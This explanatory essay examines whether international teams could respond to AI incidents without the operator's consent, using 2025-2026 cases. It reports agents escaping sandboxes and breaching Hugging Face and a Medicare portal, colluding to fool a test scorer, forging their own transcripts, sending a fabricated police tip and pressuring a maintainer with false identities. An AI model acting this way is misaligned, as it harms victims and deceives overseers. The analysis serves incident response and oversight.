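# International rapid-response teams for AI incidents when the operator has not agreed

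## What is a rapid-response arrangement, and whose consent is in question?

A rapid-response arrangement for AI incidents is an agreement, made in advance, on who will respond when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm, what will trigger the response, and what people, powers and money the responders will have. The system often runs on computers in one country while the damage appears in another, and the company in charge of those computers may refuse help, accept it late, or not know there is a problem.

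On 19 June 2026, an agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into a web portal for Australian Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, for instance through a browser or a command line.) Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, by email on 10 September. No foreign team, Australian or international, had a right to access the computers the agent ran on.

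### The terms

For emergency response, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, proposes a narrower definition. According to *Name it to tame it*, an article on its AI policy site, an incident must lead to actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that is only potentially harmful a "hazard".

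The definition of an incident determines when a team may act. OpenAI's review of the Medicare break-in found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, deleted data or kept a way back in. But the agent had made the server carry out its instructions, read portions of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether that is harm to property. A team that may act only on actual harm would have to wait until they settled the question, so an arrangement meant for emergencies has to cover near misses too.

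A control incident is an AI incident in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits the operator has set on the task or the means by which humans oversee it. The definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from three American agencies: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the event falls outside the definition. They also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity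 incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as the Medicare break-in was. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for example when an agent makes payments that nobody authorised.

Under this definition, outsiders cannot identify a control incident without knowing what instructions the agent had, and the operator holds that evidence. An agency looking at its own damaged server can see an intrusion but cannot easily tell whether a disobedient agent or a spy was responsible. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* adds that an agent's fluent account of its own conduct is no substitute for tool logs and network records. If the team's mandate were triggered only by a "control incident", the operator could therefore decide whether the team has a mandate by sharing or withholding its records.

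The operator is the company or body that runs the AI system, whether as developer, evaluator or deployer. It can be part of a government, as the UK's AI Security Institute was when it ran tests in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. The affected party is the person or organisation whose systems the AI has entered or harmed. In the Medicare case, this was Services Australia. In another case, which Dempsey recounts in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, it was the AI platform Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents breached after escaping a test environment.

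The host state is the state where the computers running the system are located. It is often the operator's home country, but operators can also rent computing power abroad. The United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If an agent run by such a tenant broke into the computer systems of a hospital on another continent, the hospital's government would have to deal with the host state, which might know nothing about the tenant.

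A rapid-response arrangement is one whose people, powers, money and trigger have been settled before an incident. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) sketches many of these parts for the US government alone. It proposes an AI emergency response unit, a hotline with trained staff, and a set of "red-lines" that determine when officials start a prepared plan. Auditors placed inside AI companies would have privileged access to security-relevant information, and regular drills would test the system. Only one of the paper's ten recommendations concerns other countries, and it covers dialogue, shared red lines and quick communication, so nobody would cross a border. States sometimes promise to keep people or equipment ready for a later international mission, which is called a standby arrangement, but that promise leaves open what those people may do on arrival and who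 sends them.

### Three consents

When somebody says that a team needs consent, it pays to ask whose.

The operator can consent to people entering its buildings and accessing its systems. Its permission gives them a defence against a charge of unauthorised access, which is a crime in many countries. It also helps them in practice, because the operator can provide passwords and engineers who know which machines matter. Permission can be partial. When OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", it consented to share only what it selected.

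A state normally has enforcement jurisdiction, the power to carry out laws by physical or technical action, only in its own territory. The host state can consent to foreign officials exercising public powers on its soil, but a company cannot give that consent on its government's behalf.

The affected party can give access only to its own systems. Services Australia, with the Australian government's approval, could have invited specialists from anywhere to examine the portal's server. They would have found traces of the break-in but gained no right over the agent or the machines it ran on. This permission is the easiest to obtain, since victims usually want help, and also the most likely to create a false impression that a team has been "invited".

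An operator may also fail to agree because it does not know about the incident. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. For some or all of that time, nobody at the company may have known enough to agree or refuse. A rule that lets outsiders act only after the operator refuses would have been useless in those weeks. In the table below, "does not agree" therefore includes operators that are silent or unaware of the incident.

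| Operator | Host state | Legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Terms of the visit: what the team may copy, who must keep it secret, who pays if the team breaks something. |
| Agrees | Does not agree | The operator cannot waive the host state's rights. Foreign officials who use public powers there infringe its sovereignty, and the operator may break local law by helping them. |
| Does not agree | Agrees | Domestic law: whether a statute, court order or licence lets the host state override the operator, and whether foreigners may take part. |
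| Does not agree | Does not agree | International law: whether anything entitles outsiders to act against the present will of the state itself. |

The last two rows differ in kind, not just in difficulty. If the operator refuses but the host state agrees, someone on the spot still has authority to give orders. A company has no sovereignty to assert against its government, which can obtain a warrant, send its own officers and bring foreign specialists along as helpers. If the government oversteps, the company can take it to court. The necessary statute may not exist, or it may cover floods and power cuts but not software, or it may admit only the state's own officers. But a legislature can repair each of these faults in advance without negotiating with anyone abroad.

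If both the operator and the host state refuse, the team has no local legal authority to act. Anything it does is an act by one or more states against another, and the states behind the team cannot fix this by changing their own laws. International law offers few possible grounds for acting anyway. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose binding measures, including force, without the target state's consent, but the United States and China can each veto them. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct, but a private company's misbehaving AI agent does not automatically mean that the host state has acted unlawfully. Necessity is a narrow defence for breaching an obligation when the breach is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. A government that misjudges any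 of these grounds faces a dispute, possibly an armed one, with another government, rather than the lawsuit it would face if only the operator had refused.

Advance consent avoids much of this difficulty. It is agreement given by treaty, law or licence before an incident, and it counts as permission when an incident occurs. A state that has promised by treaty to admit a team would break the treaty by turning the team away. An operator can make the same kind of promise as a condition of its licence. Even with advance consent, guards at the site may still refuse to let the team in.

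Host states may not be willing to give such promises. The position of the United States matters most, because OpenAI and several of its main competitors are based there. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that his country opposed any form of "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported. A government that opposes regulation might still accept emergency help, but it would be risky for a plan to depend on Washington agreeing during a crisis.

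### The ladder of intervention

"Acting without the operator's agreement" could mean anything from reading an email to removing servers. A team could take the following steps, listed from least to most intrusive.

1. Receive a notice. This infringes nobody's rights, but somebody has to read it. OpenAI's email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates a formal report to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. An emergency team needs the formal report.
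2. Demand information. Here the operator has a duty to answer. At the end of November 2026 companies still decided for themselves how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observed. Australia intends to make immediate reporting mandatory, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*.
3. Send observers. They watch and ask questions and leave the equipment alone. The auditors whom Wasil and colleagues propose, on the model of resident inspectors in nuclear safety, would already be in the building when trouble started.
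4. Copy logs, the records of what the agent did and which machines it contacted. AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident afterwards, as participants in a NIST workshop pointed out in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An early copy may be the only good evidence. It may also contain trade secrets and customers' data.
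5. Isolate a network, by cutting the connections of the machines involved. The same workshop heard that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that can reach several tools and connected services.
6. Revoke credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens with which the agent logs in elsewhere. The system keeps running but loses access to those services.
7. Shut down a system. This stops the agent along with all the legitimate work that the system was doing.
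8. Seize equipment. The team takes the machines away, including any data on them that belongs to other people.

The legal position changes when a government moves from demanding information to sending observers. Australia can issue a demand from Canberra and back it with penalties on the operator's business in Australia. But an Australian official needs American permission to be in an American data centre in an official capacity, or to copy, disconnect or remove anything there. Governments disagree about how far the same limit applies to work done over the internet. Revoking credentials may not need foreign permission, because the service that issued them may be in the affected party's own country, where the government can order it to cancel them.

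The order is only rough, since cancelling one agent's key disturbs an operator less than disconnecting a whole data centre but is higher on the list. A team does not have to take the steps in order, and it may not have time to. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This supports letting a team go straight to isolation or shutdown. But Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations unable to see how far an incident has spread may suspend entire systems unnecessarily. A team with logs and observers can better judge the spread and switch off less. An arrangement has to specify beforehand which steps the team may skip and how much evidence it needs to skip them.

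### Does an international team exist?

No standing international team for AI incidents exists as of December 2026, with or without the power to overrule an operator, and no government or international body has announced one. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, though an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered how the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. After the two presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions as one of the trip's major achievements. The Straits Times' account of his remarks does not mention a response team.

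NIST plans to revise its incident guidance and form a community of interested organisations that may hold joint exercises. In Australia, the Medicare break-in led to a government taskforce, a rapid review and plans for AI safety legislation in 2027. These are national measures, and none gives an Australian official the right to enter a data centre abroad.

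## In the incidents of 2025 and 2026, was the operator's consent the obstacle?

The operator's consent was mostly not the obstacle. No operator of a runaway agent in the incidents below turned an outside team away. Usually the operator did not know what its agents had done until days or months later. In at least one case it knew and took weeks to tell the victim. Only the American company xAI knew and resisted. Its chatbot Grok was making sexualised images of real people because users asked for them, so the case did not involve a runaway agent.

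### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of roughly 900 tests of whether an AI system can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do, and the agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. They got out on 8 July. OpenAI's technical report traces the escape to a flaw in Artifactory, the server from which the agents fetched software packages. The agents found login keys that users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had left exposed on the internet. On 11 July the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers.

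According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages through Artifactory, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

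Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. The agents' last action there came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Luck may have helped, because many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the detection was "earlier this week". Both could be roughly right, since, according to noze, several monitoring tools raised signals during the attack but nobody put them together in time. Hugging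 Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

All this time, OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again, and the two companies concluded that they had probably been investigating the same event. OpenAI's Artifactory address had also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Someone who could see both companies' records might have made the connection sooner.

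Hugging Face's containment protected its own systems but did not stop the source, OpenAI's tests. They were still running on 19 July, when agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI began stopping the tests that evening. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but they found one more version and switched it off on 29 July. A team inside OpenAI on 14 July would therefore have had tests to stop, but nobody knew that it was needed there.

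Outside power to intervene might have mattered more before the attack. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server with new restrictions. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had reached the internet again.

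So OpenAI knew about a near miss and continued the tests. Inspectors with authority to halt the tests could have kept them halted after 5 July, which would probably have prevented the attack. But they would have needed to know about the near miss and take it more seriously than OpenAI's own responders did. OpenAI now concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

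OpenAI gave outsiders access once it understood what had happened. In updates to its public disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the security company CrowdStrike had advised it since the early days of the response, and announced an outside assessment by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs.

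The need for consent did limit what the investigators could find out. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and excluded its own investigation and the later break-in on its own network. It could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR reports that, apart from marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, and it praises the company's openness. METR also admits it worried while drafting that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. For the week between Hugging Face's containment and OpenAI's discovery, the public has only OpenAI's account of what happened inside the company. A right of entry would have helped the inquiry into that week, but not the emergency response.

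The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the United Nations General Assembly established, also examined the case and published a brief on it in September 2026. Common Dreams reported that the panel found failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". That list does not include a refusal to admit outsiders. This is only weak evidence about consent, since the panel was mainly asking how agents come to pursue goals that contradict their users' intentions, but it fits the timeline.

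### The other test incidents

News of the Medicare break-in took much longer to reach the victim. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts 84 days between the break-in and OpenAI's notice to Australia, which puts the break-in on 18 June. Information Age dates it to 19 June, which makes the gap 83 days. For up to 55 days, OpenAI either did not know about the break-in or was still finding out about it. It had an internal record of the break-in by 12 August at the latest, but did not tell the Australian government for at least another 29 days. It may have spent some of that time establishing what the agent had done. There is no record of anyone having stopped the agent.

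The TechRadar article is an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, who has an interest in making the problem look large. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 of unauthorised actions during training or tests. About half of the cases reached an outside party. He estimates the true number at more than 80.

Some of the delays he lists are longer than the one in the Hugging Face case. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia, and by Anthropic's account the tip went undetected for 72 days, until about 28 September. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. A company can suspect a breach well before it confirms it, so Google may have known enough to warn the three companies during part of that time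 and not done so.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also breached three organisations in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. One model published a malicious software package, and 15 systems installed it, including one at a security company. Because Anthropic believed the intrusion was a simulation, it could hardly have refused help in responding to it.

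The UK AI Security Institute was quicker, or at least more open. Its agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the ten runs that went wrong in July, and it published an account on 4 August, at most five weeks later. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press one of the people who maintain the project to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to Eurasia Review. The last safeguard in this government test may well have been an unpaid volunteer. Investigators found no resulting harm.

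### Grok: the operator knew

In December 2025 Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them minors. Users uploaded a photograph and told the chatbot to undress the person in it. Nobody needed a forensic team to identify the operator or understand what was happening.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) recounts that governments reacted within days. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the sexualised output. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then blocked sexualised images in jurisdictions where they were illegal,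 but users elsewhere could still make them.

Just Security's article, which argues for more international coordination, goes a little too far in claiming that nobody effectively stopped Grok or could have done so without such coordination. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok without asking for xAI's consent, although determined users can get around a ban. But a ban protects people only from users inside the country who alter their pictures, so it does not help a woman in Jakarta when someone abroad uploads her photograph.

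### How long did each step take?

A dash in the table marks a date or interval that the accounts above do not give.

| Case | Began | Operator knew | Notice to outsiders | Time until operator knew | Time from knowing to notice | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Same day | Hugging Face on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July |
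| Medicare portal | 18 or 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | — |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July, to the public | Up to four months | — | — |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | About 28 September | — | 72 days | — | — |
| Three companies (Google) | May 2026 | Confirmed after about four months | — | Up to about four months | — | — |
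| UK AI Security Institute tests | July 2026 | By 4 August | 4 August, to the public | Up to five weeks | — | In one case, a maintainer who refused the code |
| Grok images | December 2025 | Within days | Governments already knew | Days | Not applicable | xAI, but only where the images were illegal |

Most of the known delay came before the operator knew about the incident. The Medicare break-in is the only case with a long, documented delay between the operator learning of the incident and reporting it, although there may be others where information is missing.

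### Would a power to act without consent have helped?

While OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face, it had made no refusal to override. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. A search warrant would not have helped at that point, because investigators had no suspect. An international team with full legal powers would have had the same problem. It could have helped by tracing the attack to its source, starting from Hugging Face's records, and for that it needed only Hugging Face's permission.

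Hugging Face would probably have welcomed help. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. The filters slowed the response, and a right to enter a data centre would not have changed that.

When the operator knows about an incident but is slow to report it, an enforceable duty to give notice, such as the reporting deadlines in some laws, solves most of the problem. By late August there was probably nothing left to stop on the Medicare server, but there was still evidence to save. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, according to the TechRadar article. If the logs had been kept for only that long, OpenAI's notice to Australia would have arrived about a week before they were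 deleted. Google's four-month delay would have outlasted them, and a team that came to examine the three companies' systems might have found the records gone.

A power to override the operator does what its supporters want only when the operator knows about the incident and resists. In the Grok case, xAI's consent was the obstacle. Even so, a team of engineers would have had little to do, because xAI could block the images itself and did so country by country. Faster notice would not have helped either, because everybody already knew about the images. The other governments lacked authority over xAI outside their own borders. The United States was best placed to use such authority, but whether it could have done so depends partly on its free-speech law.

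### Could later incidents be worse?

The case for worrying about consent rests mostly on incidents that have not happened yet. It is a serious case all the same.

The damage at Hugging Face stayed small because the agents were trying to cheat on tests. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in a single place to controlling whole groups of servers as administrators. They also obtained credentials for production databases and could change source code. Yet the only customer content they are known to have opened was five datasets connected with the tests. Agents with the same access and a task that rewarded deleting data could have done far more harm over a weekend. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, names a bank or a hospital as possible targets of a worse attack. A hospital is unlikely to have specialists who can set up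 their own AI model to decode an intruder's traffic.

An operator's records may also become less reliable. The agents researched ways to forge or delete transcripts of their own actions, and METR found small forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked. An operator could deny responsibility in good faith, relying on logs its agents had altered.

The two companies were also on good terms. Hugging Face's chief executive said that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would be an international crisis. I think such a company would have reasons to stay silent, and its government might have reasons to back it. The victim's government would suspect that the accident was espionage, and the company's government would suspect the same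 of an offer to send inspectors.

The reply is that faster detection and notice would have done more in the incidents that did happen. OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI is judging its own product with hindsight, and its staff did receive the alert of 27 June and let the tests continue. Under a newer rule, OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The rule could work well, but the staff applying it still answer to the company that wants the test finished.

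METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This would help with detection, because people outside the company would learn of earlier near misses, and it would give a response team information to act on. Even a team allowed to override an operator has to learn that there is an incident and whose agents caused it, so spending on detection and notification is useful whether or not governments ever agree on an override.

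Detection has a limit, though. If Hugging Face had traced the agents on 12 July to a foreign company that did not answer the phone, it could still have cut off its own network, as it did, but it could not have kept the agents from moving on to someone else.

The reassuring pattern in these cases may also be misleading. The public knows about most of them because the operators chose to disclose them, and a company that resists outside help is unlikely to disclose an incident. The only sign of such a case might be an unexplained intrusion in a victim's logs, which was all Hugging Face had until 20 July.

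## What could an outside team do without the operator's help?

An outside team could probably stop an AI system running in one known place, even if the operator refused to cooperate. The team would have to work through the companies that supply the operator with machines, electricity, network connections and access keys, and those companies would shut off much more than the AI system. The team would struggle to confirm that it had stopped everything, and it could not make the system safe to restart. If copies of the model were already running elsewhere, closing one site would not end the incident.

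### What containment involves

NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026, in the same guidelines that define a control incident. These practices are the closest thing to an official checklist, and they cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies drew on older guidance for cybersecurity incidents and on NIST's experience testing advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

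Several steps concern a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the agencies' advice, which the table sets beside what others could do. The agencies mainly address organisations that train or test agents, so the last column is inferred from who controls which equipment.

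| Step | What the agencies recommend | Can others do it without the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Find where the agent runs | Monitor the model, the software around it, the host machines and the network. Check similar agents for involvement. | Partly. Victims' logs and cloud providers' records can lead to the machines. Operator only: identifying similar agents. |
| Stop the agent | Shut down the affected runs automatically. Pause similar agents. | Partly. Others can stop whole machines. Operator only: stopping one run and sparing the rest. |
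| Cut its network access | Allow connections only to listed destinations, through a monitored gateway. | Yes, but more crudely. |
| Revoke its credentials | Cancel the credentials that the agent accessed. | Yes. Each issuer can cancel its own. |
| Preserve evidence | Keep the weights, saved versions from training, test environments and tamper-resistant logs. | Partly. Others hold traffic and account records. Normally operator only: the agent's written reasoning and rejected actions. |
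| Find copies of the weights | Watch the channels through which an agent could copy them. | Partly. Cloud providers can search their own machines. Operator only, for an unreleased model: describing what to search for. |
| Rebuild what it touched | Start again from verified versions. Remove back doors and hidden communication channels. | Operator only, for its own systems. Affected parties rebuild theirs. |
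| Restart | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it. | Operator only. |

Even a willing operator cannot fully resolve an incident alone. TechRadar points out that the agencies advise operators to revoke only the credentials "under the organization's control". If an agent has stolen a hospital's access key, the key still works after the operator shuts down the agent, and another agent could pick it up, as happened on OpenAI's own network in July. The hospital, or whoever issued the key, has to cancel it. The hospital also has to search its systems for anything the agent left behind, such as new app permissions, altered code or notes for other agents.

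The operator holds the more useful evidence. A victim's server records the requests that reached it, but not those that the operator's own controls blocked, which may show what the agent was trying to do. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* explains that the agencies recommend checking an agent's conduct with AI models from other families, since models can miss things or make them up. An outside team could bring such models and do this check if it had the full logs.

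How quickly anyone can collect evidence depends on earlier preparation, which NIST calls "forensic readiness" (Livesay, 2024, *NIST releases guidance on boosting cloud-based cyber incident investigation capabilities*). An operator that never kept the right logs cannot hand them over, even under pressure from a team.

An outside team is weakest at repairing the model. The agencies warn that after an incident during training, a careless correction could reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. A visiting team could hardly avoid that when working with someone else's model and training method. But it can leave the training run stopped, which may be all it needs to do in an emergency.

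### Finding the source

None of this can begin until somebody knows which machines to stop, and the victim may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs to find its three break-ins. Two of the affected organisations it reached had not noticed, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Hugging Face did notice and recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but it could not identify the source on its own.

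A trace may also lead to only one of the companies involved. SC Media describes a separate OpenAI case in which an outside evaluator, Irregular, supplied the test environment. The model's instructions ruled out internet access, but the environment had it. The name of a made-up target matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real site. Investigators who followed the traffic might have reached Irregular and would still have needed OpenAI's records to understand the model.

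RAND, an American research organisation, has run an exercise on what a government would do while still looking for the source of an AI incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, each with different players. The exercise takes 10 to 16 people, whom RAND chooses for their careers and knowledge. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

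In the first of two turns, the players faced a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world. Nobody knew the agents' motives. In each turn, the players had to recommend a course of action to the president.

They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they put great weight on attributing the attack quickly. Attribution also affects who can belong to an international team. A government that suspects China is unlikely to share its logs with Chinese engineers, but if a runaway agent on Chinese servers caused the attack, those engineers are the people to ask.

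Many players considered current capabilities insufficient. They thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as widely as in the scenario. They wanted people who could analyse an AI system quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a ready plan to find, track and shut down compromised machines. They also noted that AI talent is concentrated in private companies and that the government would need information about the AI's behaviour from the owners of affected networks.

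The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people would ask for than of what would work. RAND wrote the attribution problem into the first turn, so it is no surprise that the players worried about it. RAND then gave them the answer in the second turn. The players never had to trace the attack or persuade another country to switch something off.

### Who could act in the operator's place

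Once a team has identified the machines involved, it can look for someone other than the operator who can cut them off, since large AI systems often depend on several companies. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a draft NIST guide to AI data centres treats security as a responsibility shared by the company running the building, its tenants and the model's owner.

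The times in the table are rough estimates for the technical step alone. They assume the company already knows what to cut off and has decided to do it, and that decision may take longer than the step itself.

| Who | What it can stop | How fast | What else it would break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Machines that the operator rents, singly or all together | Minutes | Other services the operator runs on the same machines or account |
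| Data-centre owner | Racks of machines, by unplugging cables or cutting power | Minutes to hours, because staff must find the right racks | Other tenants that share the equipment; unsaved work and evidence in memory |
| Power supplier | A whole site | Hours to days, because batteries and generators take over | Every tenant, the cooling, and perhaps neighbours on the same line |
| Internet carriers | Traffic to and from an address or a site | Minutes to hours; a large site may use several carriers | All legitimate traffic on the same route; the agent keeps running inside |
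| Domain registry | The use of a web name on which the agent relies | Minutes to withdraw the name, up to a day or two for other computers to forget it | Websites and email under that name; connections that use a numerical address continue |
| Issuer of access keys | The agent's access to one service | Seconds to minutes, though some keys work until they expire | Legitimate programs that use the same key |
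| Affected party | The agent's access to its own systems | Minutes, once it has noticed | Its own service to customers |

The cloud provider is usually the best substitute for the operator. It can disconnect selected machines but leave them switched on, so the agent cannot reach anyone and investigators can still examine the machines' memory. Cloud contracts commonly allow a provider to suspend a customer whose machines attack others. But the provider may see only an account with thousands of rented machines, and not know which of them the agent uses. If it disconnects too few, the agent carries on, but disconnecting them all may close the customer's business.

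Some operators are their own cloud provider. Google, for example, develops Gemini and owns data centres, so an outside team may have no separate provider to ask. The team could still turn to the issuers of keys, or to the carriers and the power company, whose measures are much less targeted.

Cancelling keys does the least damage, at least when the agent works by logging in to other people's services. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents listed it among the areas that need more attention, along with ways to contain an agent based on its permissions. An issuer first has to know which keys the agent holds. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with incidents, advises companies to list each AI system's keys and service accounts in advance, and to work out what they can isolate "without breaking production" and how much harm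 doing nothing would do.

The carriers might have helped against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package server, and a carrier could have blocked that one address with little disruption to anyone but OpenAI. That might not have been enough, because the campaign involved four accounts on four outside services, according to SC Media, and each of those services might also have had to act.

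Cutting the power is usually the worst choice. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut, and when those run out, the machines lose whatever was in their memory.

All these companies can refuse too. A carrier that disconnects a customer at a foreign team's request risks a lawsuit, so it will probably want an order from its own government. Whether the government can give one depends on national law.

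### Strangers on an unfamiliar cluster

Suppose the team gets into the data centre with a court order but without the operator's engineers. It would be working on a cluster (a large group of machines that work together) that it had never seen before, and it could easily do more harm than the agent.

Restarting a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the only record of what the agent was doing. Cancelling the wrong access key could disable the monitoring system the team relies on. The same machines may also be serving paying customers, including hospitals. MeriTalk reported that participants in the NIST workshop stressed that responders need visibility into the system and clear responsibilities among its suppliers, but a team acting without the operator's agreement would probably have neither.

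Familiarity is no guarantee either: OpenAI's staff knew their own package server and still failed to secure it in July.

The usual reply is to place evaluators with the operator beforehand. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to hold drills and have independent outsiders assess their controls, monitoring and detection, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An evaluator who had worked at a site for months and taken part in the drills would know where the logs are, which machines serve customers and which shutdown mechanism works. In an emergency, that person could guide the visiting team, or carry out the shutdown if the operator had agreed in advance.

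That reply is sound but limited. People who assess a system have often never run it, and nobody would have asked the METR and Redwood investigators to rebuild OpenAI's cluster. Evaluators also make mistakes. Irregular said that its customers' disclosures all traced back to the same fault in one of its test scenarios.

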